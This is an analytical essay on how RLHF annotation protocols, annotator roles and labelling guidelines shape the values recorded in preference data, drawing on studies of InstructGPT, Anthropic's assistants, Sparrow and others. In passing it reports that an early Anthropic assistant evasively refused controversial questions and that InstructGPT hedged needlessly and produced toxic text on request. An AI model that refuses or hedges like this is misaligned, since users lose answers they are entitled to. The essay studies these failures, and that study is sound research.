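# How annotation protocols shape the values recorded in preference data

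## How preference data are made and what it means for them to hold values

Preference data show which of two or more replies to a prompt someone judged better, sometimes with a rating or a reason. AI companies use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After its first round of training, on huge amounts of text, a language model can continue a passage plausibly, but the continuation may be rude, false or beside the point. Nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good reply, but people can often pick the better of two, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such picks into a training signal.

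The people who do the picking, called annotators, are usually recruited through contractors. Companies train them, give them written guidelines, and decide how the question they answer is worded and displayed. The rules for all of this make up the annotation protocol. Under a different protocol, the same annotators might pick differently, and a model trained on their picks would then behave differently. So whoever writes the protocol helps decide, knowingly or not, how a model will weigh candour against tact, or a user's wishes against the risk of harm.

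### One item, from prompt to trained model

In the public dataset PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries judged replies from 21 language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses one PRISM item as its running example. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied with only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second reply.

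The reward model receives only the prompt, the two replies and a label showing which one was preferred. The preferred reply is more up to date (Zuma left office in 2018), but it is also longer, more polite and more hedged, and any of these differences might have decided the choice. This pair alone cannot show which one did, though other pairs can if the dataset includes some in which the short reply is right and the long, careful one is wrong.

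The later steps are easiest to follow in InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became the standard one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, an earlier model, to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. The team used such pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number as a reply's score. In the last stage, the model from the first stage wrote replies to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in place of human annotators, and an algorithm adjusted the model that wrote them so that high-scoring replies became more likely.

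### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each reply has a score $r$, and the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

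Equal scores give a probability of one half. Solving for the difference gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If annotators choose A 70 percent of the time, the difference in score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90/10 split gives ln 9, about 2.2. Training a reward model means adjusting it until its score differences make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities. Pairwise data therefore identify only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a high score does not mean that a reply is good. The preferred reply may be the better of two bad ones.

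The 0.85 also does not show where the split came from. Seven annotators in ten may firmly favour A while three firmly favour B, or all ten may waver, each choosing A seven times out of ten. The formula gives the same number in both cases because it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so it treats three firm dissenters as random error. In most projects, nobody sees the split for a given pair. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each to save money, so the reward model could estimate a split like 70/30 only by pooling single verdicts on many similar pairs.

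The last stage of training can then turn a modest majority into near unanimity. The algorithm aims for a high score minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, and a setting τ fixes the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the trained model's probability for a reply is proportional to

$$\text{(the starting model's probability)} \times \exp(r/\tau)$$

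Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often. With τ = 1, the trained model favours A by 7 to 3, matching the annotators' split. With τ = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never produces B. Real training only approximates this solution, but the arithmetic shows how a low τ, which is not part of the annotation protocol, can remove a view held by 30 percent of annotators from a model's behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the chatbot to the pairs without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption and penalty.

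### The corpus annotator's routine, and what preference projects drop

Linguists and developers of text-analysis software paid people to label text long before chatbots existed, for instance to mark which news articles report an outbreak of animal disease. They developed a routine for this work, and *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version.

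The team first drafts guidelines that briefly define each category and include an "I don't know" label for doubtful articles. At least two experts then independently label a pilot sample of perhaps 40 or 50 articles. The team computes an agreement coefficient, which measures how far the experts agree beyond chance, and the experts discuss the articles they labelled differently. Often they disagree because a definition in the guidelines is vague or two categories need merging. The team revises the guidelines and the experts label again until agreement is good enough to begin the full labelling. In the experience of Boudoua and colleagues, two rounds usually suffice. Projects that can afford it also have two people label every item in the full run and a senior annotator adjudicate, or settle, their disagreements.

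Preference projects keep much of the early part of the annotation process. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers screened about 40 contractors, partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers also wrote detailed instructions, onboarded the contractors, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Commercial contracts are similar. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical one, in which the buyer and a data vendor agree on an intricate instruction document and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

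Double labelling, in which more than one person judges the same pair, is the step teams most often drop. If only one person judges a pair, there is no disagreement to discuss or adjudicate. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time, but this figure must come from the minority of items that several people saw. Many teams publish no agreement figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, a paper from January 2026, cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no agreement statistics.

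Annotation protocols often also leave out an "I don't know" label. InstructGPT's contractors could skip a prompt if its meaning was very unclear, but Lambert describes an early Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Annotators used the scale to record how strongly they preferred a reply, but the project reduced their ratings to binary choices before training the reward model.

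Preference data collection keeps the cycle of revision but ends it with a different test. A corpus team revises until its annotators agree. According to Lambert, a buyer of preference data hopes that by the fourth or fifth week the data are visibly improving the model. Data can pass one of these tests and fail the other, since annotators may agree closely on a rule that makes the model worse, and labels may improve a model's results even though the annotators read the guidelines in different ways.

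### What it means for a dataset to hold values

We define the values held by a preference dataset as the trade-offs that a model fitted to its labels would reproduce.

A user might ask how to pick a lock, and annotators might compare a reply that explains with one that declines. If they choose the explanation in 70 percent of such pairs, answering scores 0.85 higher than refusing. The requests can then be made more worrying: first the user is locked out, then the lock is on a neighbour's shed, then the neighbour is away until Sunday. Somewhere along this series the split reaches 50/50 and the difference falls to zero, and beyond that point refusing scores higher. The location of that point is one of the dataset's values, and researchers can test it by fitting a reward model and finding where the difference changes sign.

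The result depends somewhat on the model one fits and heavily on the prompts in the dataset. A dataset without borderline requests contains no settled trade-off about them, so a model fitted to it will extrapolate from the rest of the data. The definition also includes trade-offs that nobody intended. If enough items resemble the one about the South African president, the dataset's values may include caution or sheer length as well as accuracy.

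Preference labels may not match the annotators' own values. An annotator who would happily teach anyone to pick locks may still mark a refusal as better because the guidelines require it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they trained on reflected the instructions, the fact that annotation was a paid job, and who was paying. They asked the same team of about 40 contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

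A developer's stated values also differ from those recorded in its dataset. OpenAI's researchers said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they collected training labels that favoured helpfulness, because putting the other two first required design decisions that they left for later. The finished model usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When instructed to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

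That gap was deliberate, but another looks like an accident. Under the guidelines, contractors were to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. This explanation is unconfirmed, and they call for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data.

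Stated values are too vague to use for labelling data. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term that everyone can endorse because it has no fixed meaning. But to collect data, someone has to decide which traits count and who defines them. The same holds when the statement of values is long and careful. OpenAI publishes its intended model behaviour in the Model Spec, but acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the spec.

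*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that annotators' responses often represent no genuine preference, and that researchers should settle what the data contain before they refine methods for combining them. The definition given here survives that objection, but it implies that a dataset can hold values that none of its annotators hold. If tired annotators who don't care about length click on the longer reply, the dataset holds length as a value, and a model fitted to it will favor longer replies.

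### Human preference data in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several signals used to train models. In AI feedback, a language model picks the better reply, often using a list of written principles, which is far cheaper than having people do it. In mathematics and programming, a checker can test the answer or run the code, and the result serves as the reward. Liu and colleagues argue that these verifiable rewards complement human feedback rather than replace it, because they usually capture a narrow notion of quality and do not directly cover tone, style or safety. Published behaviour specifications, such as the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, set out what the training is meant to achieve.

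People still help make preference data. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers it engages through data platforms. The card's one paragraph on these workers is mostly about fair pay and safe workplaces, and it gives no guidelines, headcount or agreement figures. OpenAI has thousands of contractors, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. Some labels treated as human are therefore presumably AI-generated.

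Annotators' work is also changing. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows workers for the data company Mercor. On one project, they wrote sample requests and ideal replies, then a detailed list of criteria for what made each reply ideal. They were writing small sets of guidelines, whereas earlier annotators mostly applied existing ones. One worker never learned whose model she was training, and her managers spoke only of "the client".

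Outsiders can check very little of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. His example of real annotator instructions is the set OpenAI released for InstructGPT, a 2022 model.

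## Whose judgement an annotator is asked to give

An annotator might prefer a refusal over lock-picking advice that she would happily have given herself. Her choice is right if the developer hired her to apply its rules, but wrong if it wanted her own view. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator might have and finds all of them in the research literature, where developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind.

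In the *extension* role, annotators try to answer as the designers would, because the designers do not have time to judge every pair themselves. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

In the *evidence* role, annotators supply information that the designers lack. This information may concern a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers who want to get these things right would be irrational to ignore what annotators tell them.

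In the *authority* role, annotators have a say in the model's behaviour because they represent the public. Their labels give the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees with them or the question has no correct answer. Similarly, people accept the result of a vote because of who voted, not because the result is probably right.

### One joke and three correct labels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a priest, and an annotator has to pick the best of three replies. Reply A is a joke about a greedy priest, B is a polite refusal, and C is a gentler joke about a priest who loses his glasses. The annotator finds A harmless and the funniest. The developer bans all jokes about religion. Most people in the community dislike A but would prefer C to B.

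If the annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgement, the correct label is B. If her job is to report community opinion, it is C. If she sits on a panel that represents the public, it is A, because that is the one she prefers. The panel as a whole may still choose C. But if she votes for C only because she expects others to like it, her vote counts the majority's taste a second time and her own preference goes unrecorded.

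The developer might instead want evidence about a fact, such as whether jokes like A make listeners treat believers worse. Her amusement is not evidence either way, and the developer would do better to ask someone who has studied the question.

On many items, annotators would give the same answer no matter whose judgement they were asked for. The reply that named Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, for example, is wrong whichever role the annotator takes. The role changes the answer on contested items, which are also the ones where a dataset's values are most in doubt.

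### What each role requires of a protocol

Coyne works out what each role implies for four decisions that every project has to make.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold items from the designers, or agreement | One verdict per item |
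| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold items nor agreement | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold items nor agreement | Majority vote by default, subject to fairness |

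How to check annotators' work depends on whether there is one answer to find. Gold items measure how closely annotators match the designers, which is the aim only in the extension role, where annotators apply the designers' judgement. Agreement is a good sign if annotators are converging on a policy or a fact, but a panel in full agreement is probably a bad sample of a divided community.

The roles differ most in how the developer should combine labels. Suppose annotators compare the greedy-priest joke with the refusal, and 70 percent choose the refusal. In the extension role, the other 30 percent misapplied the ban, and the developer should record the refusal as better. If it recorded the split instead, the reward model would learn a gap of only 0.85 between the two replies, as if the company only weakly supported its own rule.

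For factual questions, the case for a single verdict comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each annotator is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right 84 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 percent. The theorem also explains why expertise matters. If each annotator is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that figure further.

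When the aim is to measure community opinion, recording only the majority verdict discards the split the developer wanted to know about, because 70/30 then looks the same as unanimity.

No formula settles whose judgement it is fair to treat as authoritative. Coyne starts from majority rule, since people who lose one vote may win the next. But a small religious group could lose every vote on jokes about its faith, and Coyne allows that a developer may then need to give its members' judgements extra weight.

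Coyne recommends different roles for annotators on different questions. Annotators should give evidence about drug doses, where the facts are independent of anyone's opinion, and about offensiveness, which depends on community standards. A chatbot's tone is largely up to the company, so extension fits. The authority role applies to whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks the decision to answer or refuse needs democratic input.

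Under this scheme, the priest joke looks like a question of offensiveness, so C is the right label. But a developer could argue that humour is a matter of tone and therefore the developer's decision. Someone has to classify the question before the scheme can be applied, and in practice the developer does this.

### Mixing the roles

Coyne calls combining extension and authority inconsistent. A developer that wants faithful copies of its designers' judgement has good reason to screen annotators for agreement, train them on worked examples and override their odd verdicts. Each of these steps suppresses the independence that a representative of the public needs. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the annotator has to meet two different standards. In the joke example, the company's ban supports B and community opinion supports C, so no single label can match both.

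Coyne makes an exception for designers who want the model to follow community opinion. Suppose the company replaces its ban with a rule that the chatbot should tell jokes most users would be comfortable with. An annotator who extends the designers' judgement now has to estimate what users think, so both roles lead to C. The company should then recruit people who know its users, even if those recruits think nothing like its staff.

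Evidence and authority can also go together. Coyne borrows the example of a jury from the philosopher David Estlund. In this example, people have reason to accept the verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

Coyne names three failures that follow from confusing the roles. One is *self-defeat*, in which parts of a protocol work against each other, as when a developer asks annotators to apply community standards but drops those who disagree with the designers.

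*Fragmentation* happens when vague instructions leave annotators to choose their own roles. For example, ten annotators might share the same taste and know both the ban and the community's opinion. Four might apply the ban and choose B, three might report community opinion and choose C, and three might vote for their own favourite, A. A reward model fitted to these labels would represent ten like-minded people as deeply divided. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why RLHF papers often report low agreement.

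The third failure, *misattribution*, occurs when a developer's public account of its labels doesn't match how it collected them. A company might remove every annotator who disagreed with its policy, then announce that the public decided which jokes its chatbot tells. If the jokes then cause harm, the public appears partly to blame, although the company kept control throughout.

One of Coyne's examples of self-defeat is weak. InstructGPT's contractors were meant to extend the researchers' judgement, yet applicants also had to assess how well they could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups. Coyne sees no coherent way to combine the two. But if the researchers wanted a model that avoided offending those groups, they needed contractors who could tell what those groups found offensive, which is the exception Coyne already allows.

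Mixing roles may also do less damage than the word "incoherent" suggests, since it makes no difference on items where every role gives the same label. For the remaining items, a developer can use separate pipelines for separate qualities, as Coyne recommends. One group of annotators might judge accuracy and another offensiveness, each with its own instructions and checks. The developer then has to decide how much each quality counts in the final model. Coyne leaves that problem open, but points out that a single pipeline also weights the qualities implicitly.

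### Does "choose the more helpful reply" leave the role open?

The instruction "choose the more helpful reply" does not specify whose judgement the annotator should give. A reply may be helpful by the company's standards, in the opinion of most users, or to the annotator herself. Annotators usually have other guidance. InstructGPT's contractors were screened and talked with the researchers, so they probably knew whose opinion counted. A worker with no screening and nobody to ask has much less guidance, so the risk of fragmentation depends on the whole protocol. The size of that risk is unknown. Coyne does not measure how annotators understand their role, and lists the effect of instructions among the questions that need experiments.

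A developer can settle much of this with a one-sentence instruction. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". This instruction rules out extension, but it does not settle whether the annotators' preferences serve as evidence about opinion or carry authority. A developer can treat the same preferences as market research or as votes, depending on what it has committed itself to do with them.

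*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) measures how far two readings of a question about offence can diverge. It analyses a dataset of short online texts, each with about 20 raters. Annotators who recognised a text as humorous judged both its general offence (whether it targeted a group or would offend many people) and its personal offence (whether it hurt them or they felt hurt on someone else's behalf). The correlation between the two was 0.60, where 1 would mean that both questions put the texts in the same order. If a protocol asked only "is this offensive?", some of the disagreement in its labels would come from annotators reading the question differently.

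Answers to the general question still varied with the annotator's gender. Women tended to give higher offence ratings than men on both questions, though the gap was smaller for general offence. The pattern reversed on some jokes about religion. Men gave a pun about a Jewish pirate in mourning an average general-offence rating of 2.1, while women gave it 1.0, on a scale that ran up to 5. So a developer that asks annotators what the community thinks still has to consider who the annotators are.

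### Can a contractor hold authority?

Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority to decide for others. People can gain that authority through consent, fair procedure or democratic representation, and a labelling job provides none of these. Coyne proposes that annotators might gain it if they belong to a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by that group's judgement.

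One objection is that the developer writes the questions, pays the annotators and can dismiss them. Coyne answers that governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison helps only if the developer keeps its distance too, and annotators, whose contract the client can end, lack the legal protection that agencies usually have.

A contractor without authority may still have power, because if she alone judges a pair, as was usual for InstructGPT, no other annotator's label counters hers in training. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues discuss the "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which annotators or the people who write their guidelines set principles for everyone else.

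OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation that gave participants no authority over the outcome. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of a series of contested prompts by their own preference. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a language model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. Where they differed, researchers and a language model drafted changes to the Spec. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility".

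In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public opinion, since OpenAI kept the right to say no. OpenAI disclosed this, so there was no misattribution. It is also doubtful that the sample could have served as a legislature, because about a third of the participants lived in the United States and all had to read English. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released criteria for good replies that the same participants had written or rated, and stated that these represent the participants' perspectives, not OpenAI's.

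Even an annotator with real authority might not know whether to choose the reply she likes or the one she thinks is best for everyone. OpenAI's participants ranked the replies once for themselves and once for the world. On whether people should stop eating beef, eight of 14 gave the same ranking both times. One participant ranked a reply defending beef as cultural heritage first for themselves and last for the world.

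The public can also set the rules for labelling instead of choosing the labels. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that Coyne discusses, an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles and a language model applies them. The model's labels then reflect that group's judgement rather than the company's.

### How choices change when people know they are training an AI

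Coyne suggests that asking annotators what a system should be able to produce invites them to exercise authority. A series of experiments at Washington University in St. Louis is relevant because the researchers varied what participants knew about how their choices would be used, though the participants judged offers of money rather than chatbot replies.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum, here $10, and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cared only about money in that round would accept any offer above zero. Participants played 24 rounds as responders, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one, and received offers of $1 to $6. The researchers classed offers of up to $3 as unfair. They paid a bonus of 5 percent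 of earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. The training group rejected more unfair offers (p = 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time). The groups did not differ detectably on fair offers.

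Self-interest could explain this result, since a fairer AI would make better offers in the later session, where the bonus rate rose to 15 percent. So in the second experiment, 127 people trained an AI they would face themselves, and 107 trained one that only other participants would face. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the 101 people in the control group (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no difference between the two training groups (p = 0.69). TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports similar results from a further version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would face the trained AI.

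*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). People changed their behaviour when training an AI and kept up the change in a second session, even though the researchers told them their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers interpret this as a habit.

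It is less clear why people changed their behaviour. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. Accepting low offers earned participants more money immediately, and an AI that learned to accept them would leave more for the later proposers. Participants still rejected unfair offers, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation. Kool told WashU that they may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

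In the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw a webcam icon on every round and the control groups did not, so some of the effect may instead come from participants feeling watched. The stakes were also tiny, and we don't yet know whether annotators who compare replies all day would react the same way.

Treiman and colleagues treat the shift as a problem for AI that is meant to learn unbiased human preferences. It is a problem if the developer wants evidence of how people ordinarily respond to a low offer. In the authority role, though, the developer wants to know how annotators think an AI should behave, and the choice they make with training in mind may be the better answer. Likewise, an annotator who laughs at the greedy-priest joke might reject it once she remembers that a chatbot could tell it to millions of people. The developer should discard that label if it is studying her sense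 of humour, but keep it if it has asked her to help decide how the chatbot should behave.

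## What written guidelines settle and what they leave open

Once a developer has decided whose judgement it wants, it must write instructions that reflect that decision. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways of doing so. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one belief about which label is right, and annotators apply it even if they disagree. In descriptive annotation, annotators label according to their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. The terms come from linguistics, where prescriptive grammar sets rules for how people should speak and descriptive grammar records how people actually speak.

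A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying who finds which posts hateful needs descriptive ones. In Coyne's scheme, prescriptive annotation is suitable when annotators extend the designers' judgement, and descriptive labels can serve as evidence of people's opinions or as votes.

Disagreement between annotators in a prescriptive project points to a misapplied guideline or a gap in the guidelines, and the team can fix either. In a descriptive project, it may reflect different beliefs or a mistake, and the team can't tell which from the labels alone.

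Many datasets fall between the two kinds. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse. One gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, as a prescriptive dataset would, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators had to decide for themselves which hashtags were problematic.

### Three groups, 200 posts

To show how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowd workers to three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

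| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed criteria; disregard your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

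Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among annotators, with 0 being the level expected by chance and 1 being perfect agreement. Detailed criteria raised it from 0.20 to 0.78.

The control group matters most for preference data because its instructions most resemble "choose the more helpful reply". They defined hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members. The control group's annotators still agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinions, and annotators in both groups disagreed about much the same posts. The definition had replaced "hateful" with "abusive", which people also interpret differently.

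Two features of the design probably widened the contrast. All the posts came from an older dataset in which three annotators had split two to one, so they were harder than average to label. And only the prescriptive group was asked to set its own feelings aside, so the detailed criteria may not explain the whole difference.

No guidelines cover every case, even ones as long as the 300 pages for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. But written criteria let outsiders see which belief annotators applied and object to it, which they can't do when each annotator relies on her own unstated belief.

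### Asking about the rule or about the facts

When the criteria are clear, a team can ask annotators whether an item breaks the rule, or it can ask only whether the facts named in the rule are present and work out the verdict itself. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods give different answers, although logically they should give the same one.

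Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they took 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty participants saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Another 20 never saw the rule and only marked which features were present. The researchers counted any feature this second group marked as a violation. They call the second group's labels "descriptive", but Röttger uses that word differently, so "rule labels" for the first group and "fact labels" for the second are safer names.

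With fact labels, the average share of participants whose answers implied a violation was higher in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by up to 8 points for clothing and comments. The gap was widest on contested items. Among meals where at least a fifth of the fact labels disagreed, 63 percent received significantly different verdicts under the two methods.

Part of the gap could come from false marks adding up across features. If a careless participant wrongly marks each of three features 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false mark is 14 percent, and one mark is enough for a violation. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 11 of the 12 features also got more marks individually from people who had not seen the rule.

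Balagopalan and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. It remained when they told another group of fact labellers what the judgement was for, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict after the facts. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone, whereas a mistake about whether a dog is "large" is only a factual error.

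The difference carried over into trained models. Those trained on fact labels predicted too many violations when tested against rule labels. This reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data.

By this standard, even Röttger's prescriptive group was labelling facts, since it judged whether posts met the criteria for hate speech, not whether they broke a policy. Balagopalan's results suggest that this distinction matters. A chatbot developer might ask annotators whether a reply contains medical advice and treat every "yes" as a violation, or it might ask whether the reply breaks its rule on medical advice. The first approach would probably flag more replies and so train a more cautious chatbot, although this is an extrapolation because Balagopalan's participants judged single items, not pairs. It is also unclear which labels a developer should want. Balagopalan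 and colleagues treat the rule labels as the target because the aim is to reproduce human judgement, but a developer that wants strict enforcement might prefer the harsher factual labels.

### One medical question under three instructions

Most preference guidelines ask for several qualities at once, and it is hard to decide what to do when those qualities conflict. For example, a user might write that she took paracetamol an hour ago, that her headache is no better, and ask if she can also take ibuprofen. A frank reply would say that most adults can, and that she should take it with food, keep to the dose on the packet, and avoid it if she has had a stomach ulcer, has kidney disease or is pregnant. A cautious one would say that a chatbot can't advise on combining medicines and refer her to a pharmacist.

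The shares below are invented, and the score differences follow from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Instruction | Share choosing the frank reply | Frank reply's score minus cautious reply's |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer helpfulness | 90% | +2.2 |
| Prefer harmlessness | 20% | −1.4 |
| Be helpful and harmless, with no ranking | 55% | +0.2 |

An instruction to prefer helpfulness nearly settles which reply annotators choose. An instruction to prefer harmlessness leaves more open than it seems to, because annotators still have to decide which reply is more harmful. Some will worry that the frank reply could harm a user with undiagnosed kidney disease. Others will choose the frank reply as the safer one, because a user who gets no answer might guess at a dose and take too much.

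The 55 percent comes from assuming that half the annotators put helpfulness first and the other half harmlessness. The reward model therefore gives the two replies nearly equal scores, although hardly any annotator thought they were equally good. The trained chatbot may still strongly favor one. If it starts out equally likely to give either reply and the penalty setting τ is 0.1, a 55/45 split makes the frank reply about seven times as likely as the cautious one. A small majority of annotators thus largely settles, for every user, a conflict that the guidelines left open.

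### How four laboratories handled the conflict

Developers published unusually detailed accounts of their guidelines in 2022 and 2023. These documents are now historical, but they show four ways of handling a question like the one about ibuprofen.

OpenAI told the labellers producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness first, which favours a frank reply to a medical question. The evaluation instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues reprint, put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They allowed an exception if one reply was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain. Medical advice was listed as high-stakes, so the exception would not apply to the frank reply, and evaluators could mark down behaviour that the training labellers had rewarded.

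Even under these instructions, the contractor had to make the decisive judgment of whether an answer with warnings was less harmless than a refusal. For borderline cases, the prescriptive guidelines used the descriptive question of which reply she would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help her with the task.

Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* that they wanted to test their training methods, not prescribe what the words mean. They also collected data on the two qualities separately. In some conversations, workers asked for help and chose the better reply. In others, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one. The researchers weighed helpfulness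 against harmlessness themselves when they decided how to mix the two datasets, so workers never had to.

Workers who were left to interpret "harmless" themselves tended to reward evasion. In *Constitutional AI*, published later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that the earlier assistant often refused to engage with controversial questions, which they attribute to workers having favoured evasive replies to harmful requests. For new comparisons, they told workers to prefer a harmless reply that engaged with the request and explained its objection over one that dodged it. This time, the earlier assistant had a smaller lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful, and Bai and colleagues attribute the change largely to the new instruction. If they are right, adding one preference to the guidelines changed how harmless the same kind of model appeared.

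DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how participants received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it and judged whether it had. Their judgements were rule labels in Balagopalan's sense. One rule prohibited medical advice but allowed the kind of general information found in an encyclopaedia. An encyclopaedia might well mention that people can take ibuprofen with paracetamol, so a participant would have to decide whether the frank reply was information or advice. DeepMind collected ordinary preferences between replies as a separate task and trained separate reward models for preferences and rules, so a reply could be preferred and still break a rule.

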